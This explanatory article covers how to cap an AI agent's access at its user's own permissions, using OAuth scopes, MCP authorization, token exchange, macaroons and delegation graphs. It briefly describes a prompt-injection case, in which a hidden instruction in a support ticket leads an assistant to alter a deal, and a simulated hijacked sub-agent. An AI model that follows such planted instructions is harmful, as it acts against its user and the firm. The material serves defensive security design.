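# Limiting an AI tool to what its user may already do and see

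## What does it mean for an AI tool to act with its user's permissions?

An AI assistant acts with its user's permissions when it can do only what that user may already do in a connected business service. Companies let one program access another on an employee's behalf before language models existed (a calendar app that reads a mailbox, for example), and AI assistants mostly reuse the same mechanisms.

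An *agent*, or assistant, is a language model that can call tools, which are named functions that read data or change something outside the model. A model without tools can only suggest steps. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its "hands", opening the calendar or updating the customer database one suggestion at a time. An *integration layer* is the connector, server or gateway between the agent and the business service that turns tool calls into requests the service accepts. Many integration layers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month. Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly,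 but MCP is common enough that its vocabulary is worth learning.

### An example firm

A hypothetical firm runs three apps: Sales, Support and Payroll. Each app has four actions: read, edit, delete and manage members (adding or removing people). That makes 12 action-app pairs. Dana, an analyst, has permission for three of them, and Omar, an administrator, has permission for all 12.

| App | Read | Edit | Delete | Manage members |
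|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Dana, Omar | Dana, Omar | Omar | Omar |
| Support | Dana, Omar | Omar | Omar | Omar |
| Payroll | Omar | Omar | Omar | Omar |

"Analyst" and "administrator" are *roles*, bundles of rights that a service assigns to a user so that nobody has to grant each right by hand. Dana and Omar both connect the same assistant, with the same model and tools. If it should do less for Dana than for Omar, something outside the model has to enforce that limit.

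### Following one tool call

Suppose Dana wants the assistant to change the expected closing date of a deal in Sales. She first has to connect it to the app. She could give it her password, but according to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the program would then have to store the password and would get far more access than it needs. She could cut it off only by changing the password, which would cut off every other program too. OAuth, the standard set out in that document, replaces the password with an *access token*, a credential that lasts for a limited time and gives limited access. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in at a server the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server then issues the printing service a token, so the service never sees her password.

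MCP uses this arrangement. In the flow that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* describes, the assistant's software first contacts the MCP server (here, the integration layer) without a token. The server returns an error that points to the right sign-in service and should also list the scopes to request. A *scope* is a named permission attached to a token, such as `files:read`; for Dana's request it might be `sales:edit`. The software then opens Dana's browser at the sign-in service, called the authorization server in OAuth. Dana approves the request there, and the software receives a token.

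After that, the call itself goes as follows.

1. The application Dana types into (the *host*, in MCP's vocabulary) fetches the list of available tools and gives it to the model. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* includes a weather tool that takes a location and a choice of units; Dana's firm might have one for updating a deal.
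2. From Dana's sentence the model produces a structured call, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments: the deal's identifier and the new date. The model only writes this call. The host's software sends it.
3. The call travels to the MCP server with Dana's token in its header. Every request has to carry the token, and since the July 2026 version the protocol has no sessions, so the server handles each request on its own.
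4. The server checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server in particular. If the token lacks the necessary scope, the server should refuse with an "insufficient scope" error that lists what is missing.
5. The server sends a request to the Sales app. Sales looks up Dana's role and determines whether she may edit this deal. The result, or the refusal, goes back to the model as text.

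In the last step, the integration layer needs a second credential if Sales is a separate service, because Dana's token is good only for the MCP server. The integration layer can exchange that token for another that still carries Dana's identity. Microsoft documents this as the on-behalf-of flow, in which roles stay attached to the user and "never to the application operating on the user's behalf". It is easier to use a service credential, a key that belongs to the integration layer itself and often gives access to far more than Dana has.

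One person wants the result, a model picks the action, a separate piece of software holds the credential, and a service receives the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this separation as the central problem. It distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may take the requested action. A valid token can establish who is asking without settling whether the action is allowed. The review recommends making a new authorization decision at each tool call, because nobody granting broad access at setup can anticipate what the model will later choose to do.

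MCP does not guarantee any of this. Its authorization rules are optional, and an MCP server that runs on the user's own machine typically takes its credentials from the local environment instead. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns consent and user authorization decisions to the host and requires servers, in general terms, to "respect security constraints". A product's use of MCP is therefore no evidence that it keeps the assistant within Dana's rights.

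### The kind of action and the object

Every request raises the questions of whether the user may take this kind of action at all and whether she may take it on this particular object. Dana, for example, is allowed to edit Sales but not Payroll.

Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* has a small worked case. Alice uses an app to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. The app needs the scope `Files.Read` for Alice, and Alice needs the right to read that file. In the simplified version this means the file has to be in her own drive; the real service also handles shared files. There are four combinations, and only one succeeds:

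| | App has `Files.Read` for Alice | App lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| File is in Alice's drive | Opens | Refused |
| File is in another user's drive | Refused | Refused |

The lower left cell matters most. Alice approved the app and it has the necessary scope, but OneDrive still blocks access because Alice had no right to her colleague's file and so couldn't give the app that right. The app's effective permission, meaning what it can actually do, is the intersection of the rights its scope allows and the rights Alice has.

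A user's rights help determine both which actions an AI tool may take and which objects it may act on, so scopes alone do not settle the action. In Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, someone with a suitable administrator role can delete the organisation's registered applications, and any user can delete an application that he or she owns. The action is the same, but the administrator's permission comes from a role and the ordinary user's comes from owning that particular application.

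Security testers treat the corresponding failures separately. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, has one entry for broken function-level authorization, where a user can perform a kind of action that should be closed to them, and another for broken object-level authorization, where a user can perform a permitted kind of action on somebody else's data. The security vendor Invicti (2026) stresses that the two need different fixes, and notes that the object-level failure has held first place in OWASP's list for programming interfaces. An *object-level check* prevents that failure by testing whether this user may perform this action on this particular app, record or document. In the example firm the smallest object is a whole app. In real services it can be a single deal or payslip, and a user who may read Sales in general may still have no right to one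 confidential deal inside it.

### Acting for a user, or acting as itself

All of this assumed that Dana had signed in. A program that acts for a signed-in user has *delegated access*, and it can do no more than that user may do. With *app-only access*, the program acts under its own identity, so no user's rights limit it.

Microsoft offers a permission called `Files.Read.All` in both delegated and application modes. If an app holds it as a delegated permission for a user named Tom, the app can read the files Tom can already open: those he owns, those colleagues have shared with him or his groups, and those he can access through a role. If the app holds it as an application permission, it can read every file in the organisation. An administrator who looks only at the name could easily misjudge which files a new assistant will be able to read.

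A second case comes from Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access*. Alice writes a script that emails her team whenever a new document appears in a folder. Nobody is signed in when it runs, so the mail service checks only whether an administrator has granted the script `Mail.Send`. With that grant the script can send mail as any user, although all Alice wanted was a notification. (Administrators can narrow such a grant to particular mailboxes, but they have to do so deliberately.)

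App-only access suits jobs such as a backup program, which needs everybody's files and runs overnight when nobody is signed in. Because this access is so broad, Microsoft generally lets only administrators consent to it, whereas users can often consent to delegated access to their own data. Microsoft advises against ever using app-only access where a user would normally sign in to manage their own resources. That rule covers an assistant that answers Dana's questions, but it may not cover one that sorts the Support inbox overnight. Dana can't easily check which kind of access her assistant uses, because the chat window can look the same with either.

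### The confused deputy

A *permission cap* is the rule that a tool's rights never exceed those of the user it acts for. A story from the days of shared mainframes is the standard argument for having a cap even when the tool is well built and the staff are honest.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also modified the compiler to record which language features people used. The compiler stored these statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it the right to write files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging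 output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

A *confused deputy* is a program that is led to use its high privileges by someone who lacks them. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, which were the user who ran it and its own right to write in SYSX. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. Refusing to write to any file in SYSX would have blocked users with legitimate access to the directory, and refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the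 compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own for the statistics, so the two could not get mixed up.

An AI assistant can be in the same position as the compiler. The integration layer holds a key to all three apps because Omar needs all three. When Dana asks what a colleague earns, the layer sends the request to Payroll under its own key. That key has full rights, so the salary appears in Dana's chat. Dana doesn't have to be an attacker for this to happen, and she may not even know that she lacks access to Payroll. With a cap that limits the assistant to Dana's own permissions, the same request fails, just as it would if she tried to open Payroll herself.

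The cap is a blunter tool than Hardy's because it removes the second authority altogether. Tymshare's compiler needed its second authority to write the statistics. An integration layer that keeps an audit log Dana must not alter likewise needs a right that Dana lacks, so a cap on every right it holds would also stop it from writing the log.

A cap also doesn't stop a third party from using Dana's own rights through her assistant. A customer could hide an instruction in a support ticket. If the assistant reads the ticket and follows it by altering a deal in Sales, it has still stayed within her rights. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no firm internal boundary between their instructions and the text they are reading. It recommends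 emphasizing safeguards outside the model, in ordinary code that constrains what the system can do.

That advice fits an older and stricter rule, the *principle of least privilege*, which says that every program and every user should work with the fewest rights the job requires. Microsoft applies it to scopes, telling developers that an app that only lists a user's chats should request `Chat.ReadBasic` rather than `Chat.Read`, which lets the app read the messages. Under this rule, Dana's three pairs are an upper limit. To summarise last quarter's deals, the assistant needs only one of them, read Sales.

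## How is the tool's effective permission calculated?

A tool may do only what its token's scopes, its user's rights and the organisation's policy all allow. To calculate the result, write every possible request as a pair of an action and an object, such as (edit, Sales), and sort the pairs into three sets:

- S contains the pairs that the token's scopes cover.
- U contains the pairs that the user may perform.
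- O contains the pairs that the organisation's policy lets assistants perform.

The effective permission, E, is the intersection of these sets:

E = S ∩ U ∩ O

A service that follows the rule allows a request only if the request's pair is in all three sets. The permission cap follows, because E can't include a pair that is missing from U, whatever S contains. Adding a scope enlarges S and may enlarge E, but any pair E gains was already in U. A token with every scope the service offers gives the tool only U ∩ O.

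Suppose the assistant at Dana's firm has scopes for reading and deleting in all three apps. Dana may read and edit Sales but only read Support, so her assistant can read both. It can't edit Sales, because its token has no edit scope, and it can't delete anything, because Dana can't. If the firm's policy bars assistants from Support, her assistant can only read Sales.

| | Dana's assistant | Omar's assistant |
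|---|---|---|
| Pairs the scopes cover | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs the user also holds | 2 (read Sales, read Support) | 6 |
| Pairs left if policy bars assistants from Support | 1 (read Sales) | 4 (read and delete in Sales and Payroll) |

If a programmer writes "or" instead of "and" by mistake, the service accepts a request when the token has the scope *or* the user has the right, which gives the union of S and U. For Dana, the union has 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 pairs. Dana lacks four of these herself (deleting in each of the three apps and reading Payroll). She does hold a fifth, editing Sales, but never granted it to the assistant. A service that checks only the scope also allows the four pairs that Dana lacks.

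Under this formula, part of a broad scope can also have no effect until the user gains more permissions. If the firm promotes Dana to administrator, U grows from 3 pairs to 12, and her assistant goes from 2 pairs to 6 (ignoring the ban on Support), although nobody has changed its token.

### How platforms apply the rule

Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls the overlap of an app's permissions and its user's rights the "least privileged intersection". Its example is `User.ReadWrite.All`, which nominally lets an app read and update every profile in an organisation. An app with this permission can update every profile if a global administrator signs in, but only the user's own profile if the user is an employee with no administrator role.

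Approving this permission therefore doesn't let ordinary employees update each other's profiles. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the administrator's approval as a judgment about the application, such as whether it handles profile updates properly and logs them.

GitHub, a service where developers store code in repositories, uses a version with three conditions. An app acting for a user can access only resources that the user can access, that the app has permission to access, and that belong to an account where somebody has installed the app. The installation condition roughly corresponds to O. If a developer has installed the app only on a personal account, it can't access repositories that belong to the developer's employer, even those the developer works on every day. In GitHub's example, a user can access repositories A and B and the app can access B and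 C, so the app can access only B when acting for that user.

Some permissions come in levels. If an app may write to a repository but its user may only read it, GitHub lets the app only read. This is still an intersection because "write" includes reading as well as writing, so the two levels have only reading in common. For levels like these, a service can take the lower of the two.

That shortcut fails when the labels on the two sides mean different things. In an example from older GitHub documentation, a user named Alice wants a program called ExampleApp to create an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) in Repo A. For this to work, ExampleApp must have requested write access to issues, someone with administrator access must have installed it on Repo A, and Alice must have read permission for Repo A. Alice needs only "read" because GitHub's read role already lets her open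 issues. A service that took the lower of "write" and "read" would stop ExampleApp from creating an issue that Alice could create herself. The service has to translate both labels into the actions they allow and compare those.

Cloud 66, which sells software for deploying applications and managing servers, applies the rule to AI agents. Its *MCP permissions and scopes* describes two layers: the scopes the user ticked when connecting the agent (S) and the user's role in the account (U). An agent with the `application:delete` scope still gets a permission error if its user may not delete that application. An account owner's agent also can't delete an application without that scope, even though the owner can.

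Cloud 66 also accepts scopes that no tool uses yet, such as those for backups and firewall rules, so that existing approvals keep working as it adds tools. An agent could therefore gain new abilities under a scope its user has already approved. The user's role still limits what the agent can do, and the tokens expire after seven days.

### Why a scope does not settle whose data is meant

In Auth0's *On The Nature of OAuth2’s Scopes* (2018), Vittorio Bertocci, an architect at the sign-in software company, gives an example similar to the colleague's OneDrive file. A web app with the scope `Mail.Read` can fetch the signed-in user's messages, but the same token fails if the app puts another user's identifier in the request.

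"Mail" in `Mail.Read` means mailboxes in general, so the scope puts (read, mailbox) into S for every mailbox in the organisation, and U limits this to the user's own. To decide whether to allow a request, the service has to combine the scope, the user's identity from the token and the mailbox in the request. Bertocci's warning is aimed at developers who check only the scope and not whose mailbox is being requested.

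Scopes could be more specific, with one for each mailbox or document. The token alone would then determine access, and the service would not have to look up any rights. Bertocci accepts that this can work for very simple resources but argues against it in general. A medium-sized business may have millions of documents, so a program that draws thumbnails for one folder would need a great many tokens or a few enormous ones. The authorization server would also have to track every new document and every change in who may open it. Even on a local network, Unix and Windows instead give each file its own access list and check it when someone opens the file.

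This argument is mostly about overhead, but it also affects security. If the authorization server can't know U for every object, the service that holds the data has to compute the intersection. Dana's assistant is safe only if Sales, Support and Payroll each do this correctly.

### When one agent calls another

An assistant may pass part of a task to a second agent, which may pass part of that to a third. If Sᵢ is the set of pairs that the token at step i covers, the last agent's effective permission should be:

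Eₙ = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ∩ U ∩ O

Suppose Dana's assistant, with its six pairs, asks a forecasting agent for help and gives it a token for reading Sales and Payroll. The forecasting agent can read Sales but not Payroll, because Dana can't read Payroll. If the forecasting agent then gives a third agent a token that nominally covers all 12 pairs, the third agent can still read only Sales, because no later step can restore a permission that an earlier step removed.

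The formula is easy to write down, but something has to carry S₁, S₂ and U along the chain. OAuth has a standard method for this, set out by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693. It works as follows:

1. A program that has received Dana's token sends it to the authorization server as the *subject token*. It can add an *actor token* that identifies the program itself.
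2. The program states which service it wants to call and which scopes it wants there.
3. The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token for that service. In one of the standard's examples the new token lasts one minute.

The new token can take two forms. Under *impersonation* it identifies only Dana, so Sales can't detect that an agent is involved. Under *delegation* it has Dana as its subject and records the agent in a field called `act`. If that agent calls another, the server can nest one `act` field inside the next to record the history of the chain.

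Jones and colleagues tell services to consider only the current actor and to treat earlier ones as "informational only", so the history of actors doesn't by itself narrow permissions. Any limit on an agent in the middle of the chain must already be part of the new token's scopes. The standard lets the authorization server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, so whether rights shrink at each step depends on how a company configures its server.

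An agent can also get more permission than it needs when it requests access to several services at once. Jones and colleagues point out that listing several scopes and several target services in one request amounts to asking for every scope at every service. If an agent needs to read Sales and delete old tickets in Support, a single request for both covers four pairs of scope and service, including deletion in Sales. Two separate requests would avoid this.

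Token exchange also has gaps where agents work across company boundaries. In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing standards, including the `act` field, lack a consistent way to represent such relationships across different kinds of token, and proposes a common one.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server whenever it needs a narrower token. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token that its holder can narrow without contacting a server. A *macaroon* has an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key.

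1. The service keeps a root key K secret. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) and gives the identifier and s₀ to the first holder.
2. To restrict the macaroon, the holder writes a caveat c₁, such as "the operation is read", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). The holder passes on the identifier, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀ back.
3. The next holder can add a caveat c₂ in the same way, using s₁ as the key.
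4. When a request arrives, the service starts from K, recomputes the chain over the listed caveats and compares the final code with the signature. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

Someone who receives the macaroon after step 2 can't remove c₁, because the shorter list would need the signature s₀, and HMAC gives no practical way to compute s₀ from s₁. Adding a more permissive caveat doesn't widen the permission either, because the service requires every caveat to hold.

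In one of the paper's examples, a discussion forum holds a macaroon for reading and writing chunks 100 to 500 of a storage service for about a week. The forum gives a user a version restricted to chunk 235 and a single network address, with an earlier expiry. It does this without asking the storage service for a new token.

Macaroons guarantee that no holder in the chain has more permissions than the previous one, but not that the chain started within the user's rights. If Sales handed Dana's assistant a macaroon that allowed deletion, every agent after it could delete deals until someone added a caveat forbidding it. The service still has to apply U, either when it issues the first macaroon or when a request comes in. Another drawback, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the target service can verify a macaroon, because only it has the root key.

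Biscuit, a later token design, removes this drawback by replacing HMAC with public-key signatures. According to Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), a holder can add signed messages but can't remove any, and anyone with the public keys can verify the result. Clever Cloud also found macaroon caveats awkward because each is a string of bytes, so developers have to invent their own format and tests. Biscuit instead has a logic language for writing rules about roles, hierarchies and delegation. As with macaroons, a holder can create a narrower Biscuit without contacting anyone. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts Biscuit as an open-source project and reviewed version 6.0.0 for release in June 2025.

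Agents mostly don't get this protection by default. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, checked which standards can ensure that each step only narrows authority. By their reading, macaroons and Biscuit do so directly, OAuth and token exchange do so partly, and MCP's July 2026 authorization rules don't. They also simulated an attacker who takes over a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could reach all 8,100 when the sub-agent had received the main agent's full token, compared with an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios when the token was narrowed.

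That difference is weak evidence of how much a real company would gain. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents. The two figures also follow almost entirely from the set-up, because 8,100 is the size chosen for the environment and 1.5 is the average size of the sub-agent's task. The more useful finding is that, with narrowing, the damage a hijacked sub-agent can do depends on its task and doesn't increase when more apps are added to the environment.

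### Reducing the rights of the program that receives the call

A narrower token doesn't help if the receiving program has strong rights of its own and uses those instead, as Tymshare's compiler did. In 2011, Felt, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Permission Re-Delegation* that the operating system should reduce the receiving program's rights automatically. They studied phones and browsers, where each app has its own permissions and can send messages to other apps.

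Researchers surveyed 872 Android apps and found that 320 of them (37%) had both notable permissions and an interface that any other app could call. They built working attacks on five of the 16 apps that came with the system. The Settings app, for example, accepted messages from any app, so an app with no permissions could make it turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on and off.

Their remedy is called IPC Inspection (IPC is inter-process communication, the passing of messages between running programs). When a requester R sends a message to a program D, the operating system replaces D's current permissions with the ones that both programs hold:

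P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R)

R keeps its own permissions. If D then calls a third program, that program keeps only the permissions all three share, which gives the same result as the formula for a chain. The developers of D don't have to do anything, which Felt and colleagues considered essential because a developer has little reason to guard against an attack that harms somebody else. Their Android prototype stopped all the attacks they had found.

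Intersecting the two apps' permissions caused problems for legitimate uses. An app called Beer Cloud used a popular barcode scanner to identify beers. The scanner already asked the user before it did anything sensitive, so the intersection added no security, but Beer Cloud would still have needed the camera permission to keep calling the scanner. A strict intersection can therefore push callers to collect permissions they never use themselves, which is the opposite of least privilege. Felt and colleagues suggested that the system could ask the user for temporary permission in such cases. They also had the system start a fresh copy of the receiving app for most messages, because otherwise a caller with few permissions could have reduced the permissions of an app the user was already using.

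IPC Inspection reduces a program's permissions when the program receives a request but not when it receives a reply, which is awkward for AI assistants. Felt and colleagues chose this deliberately, because otherwise Beer Cloud would have lost access to the user's location as soon as the scanner replied. They judged attacks through replies to be uncommon. But a language model may follow instructions in any text a tool returns, and the previous section's support ticket, with its hidden instruction, reaches Dana's assistant as a reply. IPC Inspection would stop an agent with few permissions from using those of an agent with more, but it wouldn't protect the assistant from the instruction in that ticket.

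### Building delegation into the permission system

The methods described so far put limits into a token or attach them to a running program. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, put them into the database that a service uses to check its human users' permissions. Such a database can store permissions as a graph of relations, for example "Bob is a viewer of folder 1". Ibrahim and Li add agents to the graph as a separate type, along with relations that record who has delegated to whom and where each agent is currently working.

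An agent can access a resource if three conditions all hold. A user who may access the resource must have delegated authority to the agent, directly or through other agents. The agent must have an active session in a part of the organisation where such access is allowed. The delegation must also cover the resource. In one example, Bob delegates to an agent for an hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering department, to which Bob's folder belongs. When the hour is up, no resource meets all three conditions, so the agent loses access. Nobody has to revoke a token, because the system recalculates access for every request.

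What the framework mainly adds is a way to do this without rewriting a service's existing rules. For each permission it produces a new rule of this form:

allowed = existing human users ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents with a delegation chain from a permitted human)

People and agents are separate types, so the left side of this union contributes only people and the right side only agents. This avoids the fault in the earlier union, which gave Dana's assistant seven pairs. Ibrahim and Li use this separation to prove two results. First, human users keep exactly the access they had before. Second, if the system allows an agent to do something, there is a human who may do it, an unbroken delegation chain from that human to the agent, and an active session in a suitable scope. The second result holds because an agent can't be on the left side, so it must be in the intersection on the right, and membership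 there requires all three. This proof assumes that every request goes through the check and that the service's existing rules meet certain conditions.

The added work is fast enough to be practical. On synthetic data modelled on Google Drive, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long as without the agents. The mean was 2.2 times as long, so some checks were much slower than typical.

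The second result is weaker than the permission cap in one respect. It guarantees that the agent's access traces back to some human with the right, but not necessarily to the human who is asking. Suppose Dana and Omar both delegate to a shared agent, and Omar's work gives it an active session covering Payroll. If Dana asks the agent to read Payroll, the permission check finds a valid chain back to Omar and succeeds. To get the cap itself, the firm would have to give each user's assistant its own identity in the graph, or check the requesting user's rights as well as the agent's.

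## How does a service refuse scopes the user cannot grant?

A service can leave an excessive scope out of the token when the user connects the assistant, or it can include the scope and refuse the requests that depend on it. Section 3.3 of Hardt's OAuth standard (RFC 6749) allows the first approach. The authorization server may ignore some or all of the scopes a program requests, based on its own policy or the user's instructions. If the token's scopes differ from those requested, the server has to list the ones it granted.

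### From request to token

Suppose Dana's assistant requests the six scopes from the earlier example, for reading and deleting in Sales, Support and Payroll. If the authorization server checks roles, the grant goes as follows:

1. The assistant's software (the *client*, in OAuth's vocabulary) opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. The address includes the client's identifier and the six scopes.
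2. Dana signs in. If she belongs to several organisations on the service, the server has to establish which one she is connecting. She might be an analyst at the firm and the owner of a side business with its own account.
3. The server looks up her role in that organisation and compares the six scopes with those an analyst may grant. Only `sales:read` and `support:read` pass. The server can drop the other four or reject the whole request.
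4. If it drops them, the consent screen offers Dana the remaining two, and she approves.
5. The server sends the browser back with a single-use code, which the client exchanges for the token. Because the token has two scopes and the client requested six, the response must list the two.

Rejecting the whole request is harsher, because Dana then can't connect the assistant even to read Sales. Hardt's error codes include `invalid_scope`, for unknown or malformed scopes, and `access_denied`, for a refusal by the user or the server. `access_denied` fits Dana's case better, since the scopes exist but she can't grant them.

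The client needs the list in step 5 because a successful sign-in may not grant every permission it needs. Microsoft lets an app use `.default` to request a service's permissions in general instead of naming them. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user has already approved `Mail.Read`, and the app has also registered for `Contacts.Read`. The sign-in succeeds without a prompt, but the token contains only `Mail.Read`. The app detects this from the list of scopes in the response and starts a second sign-in that forces a consent screen.

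Clients may also request too much because of the scopes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server advertises. Under the protocol, a new client should request the scopes named in the server's first refusal. If that refusal names none, the client requests everything in the server's published list of supported scopes. The list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a server lists all its scopes there, including administrator scopes, clients that fall back on the list will request them all for every user who connects.

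Section 3.3 permits the role check in step 3 but doesn't require it, so a server that grants all six scopes to anyone who clicks "approve" still complies with OAuth.

### Refusing at consent or at each call

PropelAuth, which sells sign-in software, refuses these scopes on the consent screen by greying out any that the user's role may not grant. Developers who use its product can define scopes for an organisation's shared data and choose which roles may grant each one. In PropelAuth's example, owners and admins may grant `read:sensitive_data`, only owners may grant `write:org_config`, and every role may grant `view:team_members`. Users can also untick scopes they are allowed to grant. Previously they had to accept the full list or not connect.

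The developer still has to write the check that runs at each call. PropelAuth's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Authentication* describes a lookup that returns a token's scopes, the organisation, and the user's roles and permissions in that organisation. The developer can therefore check both the scopes and the user's rights from one reply, but if the check reads only the scopes, it relies on the role the user had when they gave consent.

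Cloud 66, described earlier, instead refuses at each call. Metadot, a hosted service, works similarly. According to Metadot's *Authentication & RBAC*, the user signs in with an existing account, and every tool call passes through three layers of authorization before the service reads or changes any data.

Many MCP servers may grant all of the user's rights rather than dividing them into scopes. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, gurudatta-stripe (2026) asked the makers of Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, to improve how it handles missing scopes. Someone at Cursor replied that they were having trouble finding a server with such scopes to test, because every server they used granted the same permissions as the account. This is only one person's experience, but that person's work involves connecting to these servers.

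Both designs give Dana's assistant the same permissions on the first day. They differ when the firm promotes her to administrator:

| | Refusal at consent | Refusal at each call |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes in Dana's token | 2 | 6 |
| Pairs her assistant can use while she is an analyst | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs it can use just after her promotion | 2 | 6 |
| Pairs it can use after she reconnects and approves everything | 6 | 6 |

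If the service refused the delete scope at consent, Dana's assistant still can't delete a deal after her promotion gives her the right to. She has to reconnect it first, and until then she may reasonably think it is broken. The firm or its supplier also has to maintain a second set of rules, about which role may grant which scope, and keep it consistent with the rules about what each role may do. If analysts gain the right to edit Support and nobody updates the scope rules, their assistants still can't edit it.

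Refusing at each call avoids that upkeep, but it makes the consent screen misleading. Dana approves deletion in Payroll while she is an analyst, and the approval takes effect only when the firm promotes her, without anyone asking her again. Until then, the assistant may plan around actions that will fail. Safety also depends entirely on the check at each call. If the developer of one tool forgets that check, a deletion call can go through because Dana's token already has the scope. If the token lacked that scope, any server that checks scopes would still refuse the call.

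Refusing scopes at consent can't replace the later check either. If Dana could edit her own deals but not her colleagues', the authorization server would have to let her grant `sales:edit`, and Sales would still have to check each deal. It is safer to remove scopes the role could never use at consent and also check the user's current rights at every call. The later check also covers a user who loses a role after connecting the assistant.

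### Administrator consent and administrator actions

"Administrator-only" can mean that only an administrator may approve a permission, or that only an administrator may carry out an action. The two often go together, but Microsoft's platform separates them.

Some of Microsoft's permissions are *admin-restricted*, including those for reading every user's full profile, reading all groups and writing to the organisation's directory. If an app requests one of these from an ordinary employee, the employee gets an error message because they aren't authorized to consent. Microsoft notes that a consumer might be able to grant access to the same kind of data, so the restriction is meant to protect an organisation's data from a decision by a single member.

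Once an administrator consents on behalf of the organisation's users, ordinary employees' tokens can contain the permission too. As the earlier example of `User.ReadWrite.All` showed, this doesn't give those employees an administrator's rights. The four combinations look like this:

| | An ordinary user may perform the action | Only an administrator may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| A user may approve the scope | Dana reads Sales with `sales:read` | Omar deletes a deal with `sales:delete`, which this service lets anyone approve |
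| Only an administrator may approve it | An employee updates their own profile with `User.ReadWrite.All` | An administrator updates a colleague's profile with the same permission |

Confusing the two meanings can create a security hole if a developer assumes that anyone who presents a scope only administrators can approve must be an administrator. That assumption is closer to true with PropelAuth's role restrictions, because the person who approves the scope is the one whose connection gets it, though they may have lost the role since. Under Microsoft's administrator consent, one administrator approves for everybody, so a service that relied on the assumption would let every employee do what only administrators should.

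Workspaces on Slack, the workplace messaging service, can require an administrator to approve apps that connect to outside MCP servers. According to Slack's *Admin approval for apps with MCP servers*, if a workspace doesn't require approval, members can install an app themselves, and the consent screen shows them which outside MCP servers it connects to. Otherwise, the app goes into an administrator's queue. The administrator sees the scopes the app requests and can allow or deny each MCP server individually. A server appears in Slackbot, Slack's assistant, for users to connect only after it is approved. Administrators can also limit which members may use the app, and the same limits apply to its servers.

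This approval is part of O, the organisation's policy, in the formula for effective permission. It determines whether people may connect the assistant to a service, but gives them no new rights inside that service. If Omar approves a Payroll server in Slack, Dana may be able to start connecting to it, but Payroll should still refuse her requests.

Slack requires a new approval if an app adds an MCP server from a different domain. This protects a workspace from an app that starts sending data to a new address. The rule wouldn't by itself require a new approval when an approved server gains more powerful tools at the same address.

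### Asking for more scope during a task

An assistant doesn't have to request every scope at the start. The November 2025 revision of MCP, whose changes Model Context Protocol (2025) lists, introduced a way to ask for consent incrementally, and the July 2026 version sets out the procedure in more detail. Suppose Dana connected the assistant with only `sales:read` and now wants it to change a deal's closing date:

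1. The client calls the editing tool with its current token.
2. The server refuses with status code 403, meaning "forbidden", and the error `insufficient_scope`. It names `sales:edit` as the scope the operation needs.
3. The client computes the union of the scopes it requested before and those the server has just named: {`sales:read`} ∪ {`sales:edit`}.
4. The client sends Dana back to the authorization server with this larger request. She approves it, and the client gets a new token.
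5. The client tries the edit again. If the server keeps refusing, the client may retry only a few times before it has to treat the refusal as permanent.

The Model Context Protocol advises servers to list all the missing scopes at once, because otherwise Dana might see several consent screens for one edit. Servers also have to recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one. If `sales:manage` covered editing, a server shouldn't demand `sales:edit` from a client that already had `sales:manage`. A client acting for a user should attempt this *step-up* procedure, while one acting under its own identity may give up immediately.

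A step-up adds scopes to S, the set of pairs the token covers, but doesn't change U, the set the user may perform. If Dana asks the assistant to delete a deal, no additional scope can help, because deletion in Sales isn't in U. If the service refuses the scope at consent, `sales:delete` is greyed out, the new token has the same scopes as the old one, and the retry fails again. If the service refuses at each call, Dana approves `sales:delete` and the client receives a token that contains it, but Sales still rejects the deletion.

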